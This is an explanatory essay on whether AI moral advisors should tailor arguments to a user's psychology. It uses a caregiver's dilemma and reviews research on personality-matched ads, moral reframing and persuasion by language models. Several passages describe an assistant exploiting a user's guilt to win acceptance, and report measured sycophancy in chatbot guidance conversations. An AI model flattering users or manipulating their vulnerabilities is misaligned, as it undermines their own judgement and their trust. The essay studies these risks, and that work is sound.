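# Should AI moral advisors tailor their arguments to the user's psychology?

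## What is a psychologically tailored moral argument?

A psychologically tailored moral argument is an argument about what someone ought to do, with reasons or wording that an AI moral advisor chose because of that person's personality, identity, values, emotional state or vulnerabilities. Choosing them because of facts about the person's situation is also tailoring, but it is not psychological tailoring. An AI moral advisor is any AI system that a person consults about what is right or what they ought to do. Philosophers have proposed systems built for this purpose, and many people already ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude moral questions.

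Friends, priests and doctors often tailor moral arguments to the person they are talking to, and few people mind. The practice raises new questions when a commercial system can do it for millions of people at once, using stored records of what they have said.

### Two proposals and the present practice

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that applies the user's own moral principles. The user states what matters to her, or answers questions from which the system works out her principles. The system then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit. In one example, someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. The system's advice always takes the form "if these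 are your principles, then you ought to do this." Giubilini and Savulescu would add "moral filters", limits set with the help of moral experts, so that the system would not advise anyone to kill or steal. Within those limits, a Catholic could choose a version that Catholic experts had helped to program, and a utilitarian could choose a different one.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objected that this leaves the user too passive. She chooses her values, receives a recommendation and accepts or rejects it. She never has to understand how the recommendation follows from her values, and the system does not encourage her to question them. They proposed a system that asks questions, as Socrates did. The user gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the system asks for her reasons and points out when two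 of her claims contradict each other, when a claim has no scientific basis, or when a word she relies on has other meanings.

Both proposals include sensors that would warn the user when her bodily or emotional state is likely to distort her judgement, for instance when she is short of sleep or has gone too long without food. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the advisor could engage with a person's "morality and psychology" and perhaps even act as a "persuader". Lara and Deckers expect people to trust an assistant more if its language suits their personality and mood. An advisor could therefore use its reading of the user's mood to put her on her guard or to make her more likely to accept its advice, and neither paper says much about how to keep these two uses separate.

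Many people now ask chatbots for personal advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, people were asking what they themselves should do. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those conversations. Ethics was a separate category outside the top four, but this surely undercounts moral questions, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about what a daughter owes her sick father could easily be filed under health or relationships.

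Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they use chatbots for emotional support. That is about a fifth of chatbot users, since 51% of adults in the same survey do not use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults who use the internet said in a May survey that they turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, which is a broader category. Neither figure measures use for moral questions specifically.

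To tailor an argument, a chatbot needs information about its user. Giving it information that the user has stated, that the system has stored, or that the model can infer is called personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows two simple ways to do this. In a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. In one condition, a language model turned each participant's answers to a long questionnaire into a short written portrait. A score of four out of five on one scale became "often stays on task", and a high "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". The researchers put the portrait into the chatbot's instructions, along with guidance on how to use it. In another condition, the chatbot received a running summary of the earlier days' conversations and no questionnaire data. Neither method required retraining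 the model for each person.

### Six objects of tailoring

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) quotes an older definition of tailoring by Hawkins and colleagues: "any of a number of methods for creating communications individualized for their receivers". This definition is broad, and an example helps to distinguish the kinds of tailoring it covers.

Helen is a bookkeeper in her fifties. Her father has dementia and lives with her, and she asks an AI assistant whether she should move him into a care home. The assistant has records from earlier conversations of her savings, her Catholic faith and many small signs that she is conscientious. It also has a record of her guilt about her mother, who died in the spring after a fall at home while Helen was asleep upstairs. Suppose the assistant concludes that her father should move. It could argue for this in at least six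 ways, depending on which facts about Helen it uses.

The assistant could begin with the facts of the case: "Your father has walked out of the house at night twice this month, and you cannot both sleep and watch him. The home has staff awake all night, and your savings would pay its fees for about three years. He should move." This argument is tailored to Helen's circumstances, such as her savings, but not to her psychology. Without this tailoring, the assistant could offer only general remarks about care homes.

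The assistant could also adapt its argument to what Helen knows. Suppose she asks whether her father will settle down once he gets used to the new locks. The assistant might answer, "He probably won't. His illness damages the memory he would need to get used to them, so the nights are likely to get harder. He should move before an accident forces the decision." For a nurse on a dementia ward, the assistant could leave out the explanation about memory.

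Moral reframing means arguing for a position from moral values the listener already holds. One widely used account of those values is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, moral intuitions rest on a handful of concerns: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity. People give these concerns different weights, which researchers measure by questionnaire. In American samples, liberals tend to rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives weight the concerns more evenly. Giubilini and Savulescu cite this work to explain why most people find it hard to weigh rival moral principles. If Helen puts loyalty first, the assistant could write: "Your family does not abandon its own, and this would not be abandoning him. You could sit with him every afternoon as his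 daughter, instead of guarding him every night until you are too tired to be kind." For someone moved mainly by suffering, the assistant would focus on how frightened the father is at three in the morning.

An appeal to identity draws on the groups a person belongs to and identifies with. An advisor might tell Helen, "You are a Catholic, and Catholics honour their parents. Many families in parishes like yours have honoured a father by finding him good nursing." The argument depends less on what Helen values than on what people like her do. The two are hard to separate, because her faith is also a source of her values. And if her father wants to hear Mass, whether the home has a chapel is a relevant fact of the case.

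Personality is how someone characteristically thinks, feels and behaves. Psychologists most often describe it by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a scale, so everyone has a score on all five, usually from a questionnaire that asks how well short statements describe them. People high in conscientiousness are orderly and dependable and like to plan. People high in neuroticism worry more and feel distress more readily. For Helen, who is high in conscientiousness, the assistant could write: "You have never been someone who leaves things to chance. The responsible course is to put his name down this week, fix a date and do this properly." Her conscientiousness lets the assistant predict which description of the move will appeal to her, but it is not a reason why the home would be better for her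 father.

The last category is vulnerabilities, which are lasting or passing conditions, such as grief, loneliness or guilt, that make a person easier to influence against their own judgement. An advisor might appeal to a user's guilt by saying, "You have told me that you cannot forgive yourself for being asleep when your mother fell. Your father is on the same stairs every night. Do not be asleep a second time." Most readers will be uncomfortable with this argument, even though nothing in it is false and the danger on the stairs is real.

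Some of these arguments would work just as well for the opposite conclusion. The assistant could appeal to Helen's guilt by saying, "You were not with your mother at the end. Do not let your father die among strangers." It could appeal to her conscientiousness by saying that a person who finishes what she starts should not hand her father over halfway. The argument from the facts is harder to reverse, because the assistant would have to leave out the night-time wandering or lie about it. An argument that supports either conclusion equally well probably has little to do with which conclusion is right. This is only a hint, because loyalty can also support either conclusion, and Helen's loyalty to her father does bear on what she ought to do.

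### Content, framing, tone and verdict

An advisor can tailor four parts of its advice to the six objects. The content is the set of reasons it gives. The framing is the terms, examples and comparisons it uses to present those reasons. The tone is its manner, such as warm or dry, blunt or gentle. The verdict is its conclusion. An advisor can change any one of these without changing the others, and researchers have designed experiments that rely on this.

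Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, separated ChatGPT's verdict from its argument. Participants read a transcript in which ChatGPT gave advice on sacrificing one life for five. They then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Some participants read ChatGPT's full answer, while others read a version from which the researchers had deleted every sentence of argument, leaving only the recommendation in its original words.

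Yazan and colleagues varied the framing and tone of arguments while keeping their content the same. Their 407 participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using prepared arguments. With adapted framing, it explained the arguments through analogies and terms from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. With a warm tone, it opened by praising the question and added emojis. Some participants got both adaptations, and some got neither.

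Helen's assistant could do all of this. Without changing the reasons it gives, it could offer its condolences first and, because she keeps books for a living, describe her lost sleep as a debt that has been growing since the spring.

If the assistant told Helen to keep her father at home because she seemed to hope for that answer, it would be showing sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer that the user seems to want. Using an automatic grader, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations in its sample, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An assistant that tailors its argument psychologically can instead keep the conclusion fixed and use whatever will persuade the person to accept it.

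### Understanding and acceptance

Two advisors can use the same fact about Helen for different purposes. Tailoring for understanding is meant to help a person grasp and assess a reason, whatever they then decide. Tailoring for acceptance is meant to make the person more likely to agree with a conclusion the advisor has already chosen. One way to tell them apart is by what counts as failure. If Helen understands the explanation about memory and locks, thinks it over and keeps her father at home, the explanation has still succeeded. The argument about the stairs has failed if she keeps him at home, because its only purpose was to persuade her.

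What an argument is tailored to does not settle which of the two is going on. Take her guilt again. The assistant could write: "You lost your mother a few months ago and you blame yourself. That may be pushing you towards whichever choice feels like making amends. Would you see this differently if she were still alive?" This is psychological tailoring, and it uses the most sensitive thing in the record, but it recommends nothing. It is close to what Lara and Deckers had in mind when they wanted the system to warn people about conditions that impair their deliberation. The assistant can also use a dry financial fact to win her acceptance, by mentioning that her savings will cover three years of fees and leaving out what happens in the fourth.

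The literature does not always separate the aim of helping people understand a moral argument from the aim of getting them to accept it. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) firmly favours understanding. It argues that the technology should increase a person's capacity to decide reflectively for themselves, rather than influence behaviour directly. Lara's earlier paper with Deckers is less strict, and ends with the hope that, in dialogue with a reliable machine, "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult". The definition from Hawkins and colleagues adds that the individualised message is expected to have larger intended effects, which makes acceptance part of the purpose of tailoring.

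A single sentence can serve both aims. A warm opening may calm Helen enough to think, and it may also lower her guard. One would ask about a human advisor's intentions, but with a chatbot it is easier to look at its instructions and at what its training rewarded, for example whether users could afterwards state the considerations on each side or whether they ended up agreeing.

Helen has asked an AI assistant what she ought to do, and it has information about her circumstances, knowledge, values, identity, personality and vulnerabilities. Which of these, if any, should a rule bar it from using when it chooses the content, framing and tone of its argument? A rule could forbid any use of guilt or grief, for example, but that would block the warning about making amends as well as the argument about the stairs. A rule against tailoring for acceptance would allow the warning, but someone would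 have to establish the purpose of a given sentence.

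## Do messages matched to a person's psychology persuade better?

A ban on psychological tailoring would prevent little if arguments fitted to a person's traits persuaded no better than ordinary ones. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested for decades whether they do, mostly with one-way messages such as advertisements, charity appeals and short political texts. These are simpler than a conversation with a chatbot because the reader cannot reply and the message does not change in response to her reaction.

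Experiments can compare a message matched to the reader's traits with a mismatched one, written for someone with different traits, or with a generic one, written for nobody in particular. When a matched message persuades better than a mismatched one, the match may have helped or the mismatch may have hurt. The comparison with a generic message matters most in deciding whether to ban tailoring, because an advisor that stopped tailoring would presumably use generic arguments.

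The answer also depends on whether researchers ask readers how persuasive a message seemed, ask what they now think about the issue, or watch what they do. A reader can call a message persuasive without changing her mind.

### Why a match might help

The usual explanation for why matched messages would persuade better is that they seem more personally relevant. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory of persuasion, people examine the arguments in a message when they are motivated and able to. Otherwise they rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. Personal relevance motivates readers to examine the arguments. This helps the persuader only if the arguments are good, since a reader who examines them will also notice weak ones.

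A match may also make a message easier to process. People read familiar terms with less effort, and they tend to take that ease as a sign that a claim is true. Helen, the bookkeeper deciding about her father's care, would follow a comparison with bookkeeping more easily than one with sailing, although neither bears on whether her father should move.

Another explanation is that matched messages fit people's self-image. People like to make choices that express who they think they are, so an outgoing person may want a phone partly because the advertisement presents it as a phone for outgoing people. Group membership can work similarly. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites social identity theory, which predicts that people trust a message more when it appeals to a group they belong to.

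These mechanisms affect the reader's judgement differently. Tailoring that makes readers pay closer attention to the arguments could help them understand those arguments. Ease of reading and an appealing self-image can make readers more likely to agree without improving their understanding of the reasons. Most experiments measure only whether people respond better to a matched message, not which mechanism is responsible.

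The same mechanisms explain why a mismatch can backfire. A reader who sees that a message was written for someone else may decide that it doesn't concern her, and Caffier and colleagues suggest that it then seems less relevant than a generic appeal would. If Helen had left the Church years ago, an argument about what Catholics owe their parents would probably persuade her less than one that left religion out. A system that infers traits from old conversations will sometimes get them wrong, so its average gain from tailoring will be smaller than the gain from a correct match.

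### Advertisements matched to personality

*Personalized Persuasion* (Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen, 2012) tested five advertisements for the same mobile phone, each tailored to one of the Big Five personality traits. The version for extraverts promised excitement, and the version for people high in neuroticism promised safety. The 324 participants rated an advertisement more favourably the better it fitted their own personality. However, the study didn't test whether they would buy the phone. All five advertisements were also tailored to some trait, so the ratings don't show how a good generic advertisement would have done.

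An older laboratory experiment came closer to the case of an AI moral advisor because it used computer-generated advice. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports that its participants found the source more credible and were more likely to change their initial opinion when the advice matched how dominant they were.

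Matz and colleagues tested whether matching also works outside the laboratory, on people who have never filled in a personality questionnaire. Facebook let advertisers select users by the pages they had "liked", but not by personality. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality database, which linked the Likes of millions of users to their scores on a 100-item personality test. They picked out Likes that went with very high or very low scores. Liking "Stargate", for example, went with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. The researchers then bought advertisements aimed at users with those Likes.

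A campaign for a British beauty retailer showed women advertisements written for introverts or for extraverts. It reached about 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. Matched advertisements led to about 15 purchases for every 100,000 women reached, compared with about 10 for mismatched ones.

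A smaller campaign for a crossword app matched advertisements to users' openness to experience. Users who saw a matched advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install the app, but the difference came mainly from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed it at similar rates whichever version they saw.

Only the last campaign, for a puzzle game, compared a tailored advertisement with the company's ordinary one. The researchers found that people who liked similar games were on average introverted, and replaced the usual promise of "intense action" with a suggestion to wind down after a hard day. Installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the users reached. Both versions went to the same introverted audience, so the new wording might have worked better on everyone. However, Matz and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that this is not the whole explanation.

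Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design could not support a causal conclusion because it did not randomly assign users to advertisements. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform's software selects which members of that audience see each advertisement, favouring those it predicts will respond. Two advertisements aimed at introverts can therefore reach different introverts, so a difference in sales may come from the people rather than the wording.

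Matz and colleagues replied in *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software can distort field studies but was very unlikely to have produced their results. Advertisements had done better with the audience they were written for in campaigns with different products, traits and methods, so the software would have had to favour the matched pairings repeatedly by accident. Matz and colleagues also encouraged other researchers to repeat the test with newer Facebook tools that allow unbiased comparisons.

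The reply makes it less likely that the whole effect is an artefact, but it can't replace random assignment, and the size of the effect remains uncertain. In the beauty campaign, matched and mismatched advertisements drew clicks at the same rate, so the difference in purchases arose entirely among the roughly 10,000 users who clicked. These users had selected themselves, so the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the match.

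### Political microtargeting

Microtargeting means sending people different persuasive messages based on data about them. It became a public scandal in 2018, when journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people through a personality quiz app. The data collection is well documented, but nobody has published a controlled test showing that the firm's personality profiles changed how people voted. Matz and colleagues mention media reports that a 2016 campaign used psychological profiles to keep people away from the polls, but say it is uncertain whether the reports are true.

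A campaign can persuade people without microtargeting by testing several messages and sending the most effective one to everybody. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured what targeting adds to this approach. They tested a set of policy advertisements in advance and used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people. In a new survey experiment, they compared targeting with simpler strategies, including showing everyone the single best message.

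When all the messages aimed to change the same policy attitude, the targeted strategy outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies the researchers studied. It was also smaller in another experiment that used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person.

Targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several, such as ideology, age and moral values together. David Rand, a coauthor, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." This is hard to reconcile with a 70% advantage unless he meant microtargeting from detailed profiles. If the single-attribute result also holds for AI advisors, an advisor might get most of the available benefit from one well-chosen fact about its user, and a rule that only limited how much it may store would do little to make its arguments less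 persuasive.

### Matching values and motives

The experiments on moral reframing are more relevant to moral advice than those on phone advertisements because they used arguments about what is right. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer found that American newspaper columns and public-service advertisements about the environment mostly appealed to care and the prevention of harm, which suits liberal readers best. The researchers then wrote a message about purity, which described how pollution contaminates the air, the water and people's bodies. Among people who read it, the usual gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

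Feinberg and Willer extended the idea in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), which reports six studies. Conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals were more supportive of military spending when the argument was that the armed forces give poor and minority Americans a fair chance. When asked to write arguments that would persuade the other side, most people still appealed to their own side's values.

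These studies measured what people thought about the policy, not just how they rated the message. They often compared the matched argument with one based on values the reader cares less about, which is a kind of mismatch. This comparison is fair in politics, where people usually argue that way. An AI moral advisor would not have to argue that way, and could give several kinds of reasons without guessing which its user cares about most.

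Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, combined 702 experimental tests of motivational matching, which means fitting a message to the reader's goals, values or other motives. The tests had about 206,000 participants in total. The average correlation between matching and persuasion was .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22). If half of all readers ended up in favour of a proposal, a correlation of this size would correspond to about 60% in favour among those who read the matched message and 40% among those who read the comparison message.

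This is good evidence that matching to motives can work, and the average effect was larger than earlier reviews had found for other kinds of matching. The outcomes included attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But the figure is an average over very different experiments. In this literature, the comparison message sometimes runs against the reader's motives, so the gain over a well-written generic argument may well be smaller. The review covers research only up to December 2018, before chatbots could write the messages.

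### Messages written by language models

A language model can write a separate version of an advertisement for each of a million people at almost no cost, which a human copywriter can't do. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a short prompt that named or described a psychological profile and asked for a message to suit it. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, they matched messages to personality, political ideology or moral foundations, on subjects that included consumer products and climate action. They concluded that the personalised messages had more influence than messages that weren't personalised.

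One of their tests used advertisements for an iPhone. People high in openness or extraversion rated the advertisement written for their trait as more effective. Participants also said how much they would pay for the phone. With the extraverted advertisement, people who scored one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay $33 more on average. The equivalent difference for openness was $19, but it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Participants only answered survey questions and did not have to spend any money.

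Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, tested political advertisements on four British samples with 2,851 participants in all. Each participant saw ten advertisements in the style of Facebook posts and rated each one's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. In the later two studies, a language model rewrote the advertisements to suit people high or low in openness. Participants rated advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive.

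Both papers show that a model can write messages that people with a given trait prefer. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that models do this roughly as well as human experts. When 400 participants saw advertisements tailored to openness or neuroticism, they chose the model's version over the human's 51.1% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. In a second test, the advertisements used general techniques instead, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and 800 new participants chose the model's version 59.1% of the time. This test compared model and human writers, so it doesn't measure what matching adds, but it suggests that a model's advantage over human writers need not depend on knowing the reader.

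Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether information about the reader made a model more persuasive. They built a web application that inserted participants' answers about their demographics and politics into GPT-4's prompt and generated a message for each person in real time. In a randomised experiment, 8,587 people read targeted messages, untargeted messages or none, and then rated their agreement with political positions. The targeted messages raised agreement by 4.83 percentage points on average and the untargeted ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). Changing the type or number of attributes used for targeting did not alter the overall result.

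This study is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model needs personal information to persuade, because it used random assignment, included a generic comparison and measured what people believed afterwards. It shows that a model can change people's minds about as well without demographic and political facts about them, so a ban on using those facts might leave most of its persuasive power intact. The model didn't receive personality scores, so the study doesn't show that personality matching fails.

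### A test with donations

Caffier and colleagues compared how matched, mismatched and generic messages affected donations. In two experiments, American participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Each participant had a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among the charities.

The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. A matched post addressed the participant's own group, and a mismatched post addressed a very different one. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a mismatched post written for young, secular, left-leaning women. This is closer to tailoring by identity than by personality.

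In the first experiment, with 658 participants, matched posts raised no more money than generic ones, while mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. A matched post therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more for charity than a generic one. Mismatched posts did not raise measurably less than generic ones this time.

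Caffier and colleagues suggest that matching worked in the second experiment because its human writers were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves. The first experiment's writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science, who had to address many different groups. This explanation is plausible but weak, because the model's posts were the same in both experiments and the benefit of matching in the second did not differ reliably between human and model posts.

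Whether a model or a person wrote a post made about as much difference as whether the post matched the reader's psychology. In the second experiment, the model's posts received 13.3% of the bonus and the human posts received 10.5%.

### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

The positive results for personality-matched messages from language models come mostly from people's ratings of the messages. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overestimate persuasion, because people may give answers that seem desirable or may be judging a hypothetical situation. When a study in their review reported several outcomes, they preferred measures of intention or actual compliance to ratings.

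Simchon and colleagues defend using ratings. They argue that clicks are a suitable measure for consumer products but not for whether someone endorses a political idea, and they cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of .41 between rated persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. That correlation is sizeable, but it could arise even if a message changed nobody's mind, since people who already agree with an advertisement are likely to call it persuasive.

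In the donation experiments, differences in persuasiveness ratings did not always match differences in donations. People who rated a post as more persuasive tended to give more, with correlations of .34 and .38. But in the second experiment, readers rated the model's matched and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, even though matched posts overall raised more money than generic ones. Readers rated the model's mismatched posts lower, at 4.55, yet mismatched posts overall raised about as much as generic ones.

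The evidence is therefore uneven across the kinds of tailoring an AI moral advisor might use. Experiments on values and motives have often measured changes in attitudes and sometimes in behaviour. The main evidence on personality is ratings, stated willingness to pay and a set of Facebook campaigns without random assignment. None of the individual experiments described here matched a message to a reader's guilt, grief or loneliness, so they give no estimate of how well the argument about Helen's father on the stairs would work.

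## Does a chatbot persuade better when it has personal information about the user?

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer the user's objections. It might be even more persuasive if it had personal information about her. Two well-known experiments on this seem to conflict. In one, with 900 participants, GPT-4 was much more persuasive than human opponents when it had six facts about the person it was debating. In the other, with almost 77,000 participants, personal information increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

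### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people in the United States for short online debates. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A website then paired them with another participant or with OpenAI's GPT-4 and drew one of 30 propositions, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 and were then randomly assigned a side to argue. Over about ten minutes they wrote an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again. They found out whether their opponent was a person or a model only at the end.

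Some opponents, both human and AI, could see the participant's answers to the six questions. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing. This information was still limited. It included political affiliation and ethnicity, which are part of many people's identity, but no personality scores and no record of anyone's fears or losses.

With the six facts, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of winning agreement than a human opponent who lacked them (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the facts, its odds were 21.9% higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. Human opponents got no measurable benefit from the same facts, perhaps because they had to read and use them under a time limit.

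To isolate the effect of personal information, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without it, because a comparison with human opponents also reflects the model's skill. The published figures imply that GPT-4's odds of persuading its opponent were about 49% higher with the information (1.812 divided by 1.219). If the information made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 25 such experiments (P = 0.04). But only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and a result this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is compatible with a true gain anywhere from almost nothing to a doubling of the odds.

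The researchers also sorted the topics into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them tend to be, using ratings from a separate group of 60 Americans. On the ten topics with the strongest opinions, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal facts over human opponents was 64.2% and no longer significant (P = 0.14). This is weak evidence that tailoring works less well against strong opinions, since only 50 people debated those topics with that version of GPT-4. The analysis the researchers originally planned, which left out the human opponents with personal facts, found a significant effect in all three groups.

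It isn't clear how the personal information helped. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with or without it, and relied on logic and factual knowledge either way. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the information changed which issues GPT-4 raised.

### What "81% higher odds" means

It is tempting to shorten this result to "81% more persuasive", but that would be wrong. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For each level *a* on the five-point scale, Salvi and colleagues estimated

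odds = P(A > a) / P(A ≤ a),

where A is the participant's agreement with the opponent's side after the debate.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 people who debated a human ended up above some level of agreement. The odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812, which corresponds to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or about 64%. So GPT-4 with personal facts would bring about 64 people above that level, 28% more than the human did. If only 20 out of 100 had ended up above it after debating a human, the same rise in odds would bring the number to about 31. GPT-4 doesn't persuade 81% more people in either case, and the 81.2% figure doesn't directly measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

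Put another way, the paper reports that personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. This figure excludes ties, which are probably common on a five-point scale.

In a simpler analysis in the same paper, GPT-4 with personal facts moved people 0.36 of a point further towards its side, on the scale from 1 to 5, than a human opponent did. Part of that difference arose because participants in all the other conditions tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to argue. Writing a case for that side may have made it more convincing to them. Someone asking for moral advice, like Helen, would not have to spend ten minutes arguing against the assistant.

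The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which covers studies available by May 2025, contains 12 estimates that compare language models with human persuaders. On average, the two were equally persuasive. The model had personal information in only one of the 12, which came from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

### A much larger test

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had already found that targeting added nothing measurable to one-way political messages. Hackenburg then led a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in a far larger study of conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues, drawn from a set of 707, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with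 a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation raised agreement by 9.4 percentage points.

The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, they added the participant's first rating, and her written reasons for it, to the model's instructions. They also trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating and reasons and nine other facts, such as age, political party and trust in AI. In the most elaborate version, a second model with the same information about the participant chose from at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, picking the one it predicted would persuade her most.

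Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. The interval excludes zero, so the study supports the claim that personal information helps, but the benefit is only about a twentieth of what an average conversation achieved.

The models' instructions mattered more than personalisation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence beat the basic prompt, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, by 2.29 points. That gain was about five times the benefit of personalisation.

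Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, even though both methods require attention to the individual. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before making any argument.

The result for moral reframing seems to conflict with Feinberg and Willer's success with it. But they knew their readers' politics and wrote the messages in advance, while Hackenburg's models often had to guess which values mattered to the person. Hackenburg's comparison was also tougher, because a model with the basic prompt could use any kind of argument. So reframing may well persuade better than a mismatched argument but less well than a good general one.

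### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects in a real campaign could differ.

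In the first experiments, the model tailored its answers to political preferences that every participant had given beforehand. According to Yazan and colleagues, personalisation was the most effective strategy in a later analysis of these conversations. But the experiments had no comparison group that received untailored answers, and a strategy can look effective because the model used it in conversations that were going well anyway.

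The Polish experiment included a version without personalisation, which had no detectably smaller effect on whom participants said they would vote for. The results for turnout were less clear. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, personalised conversations in his favour raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with conversations in favour of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki. Without personalisation, this effect was 5.2 points weaker, so it disappeared. Among Nawrocki's supporters, even personalised conversations in his favour had no significant effect on turnout. Personal information may therefore help to mobilise people who already agree, but one result from one side of one election is weak evidence for that.

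As in Hackenburg's study, facts made more difference than personal information. In Canada, conversations in favour of Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was 2.5 points.

### When tailoring backfired

In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a chatbot argued against the experts. The neutral version, which didn't mention the participant's background, was the most persuasive. Explaining the arguments through the participant's work or hobbies reduced the chatbot's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, and so did a warm tone. A version that did both was about as persuasive as the neutral one.

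Part of the reason may be that the tailoring was obvious. The assistant said it would explain things "based on your background", and participants may have taken this as a sign that it was trying to win them over. The analogies also made each answer about 21 words longer without adding any information about the budget. When the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant.

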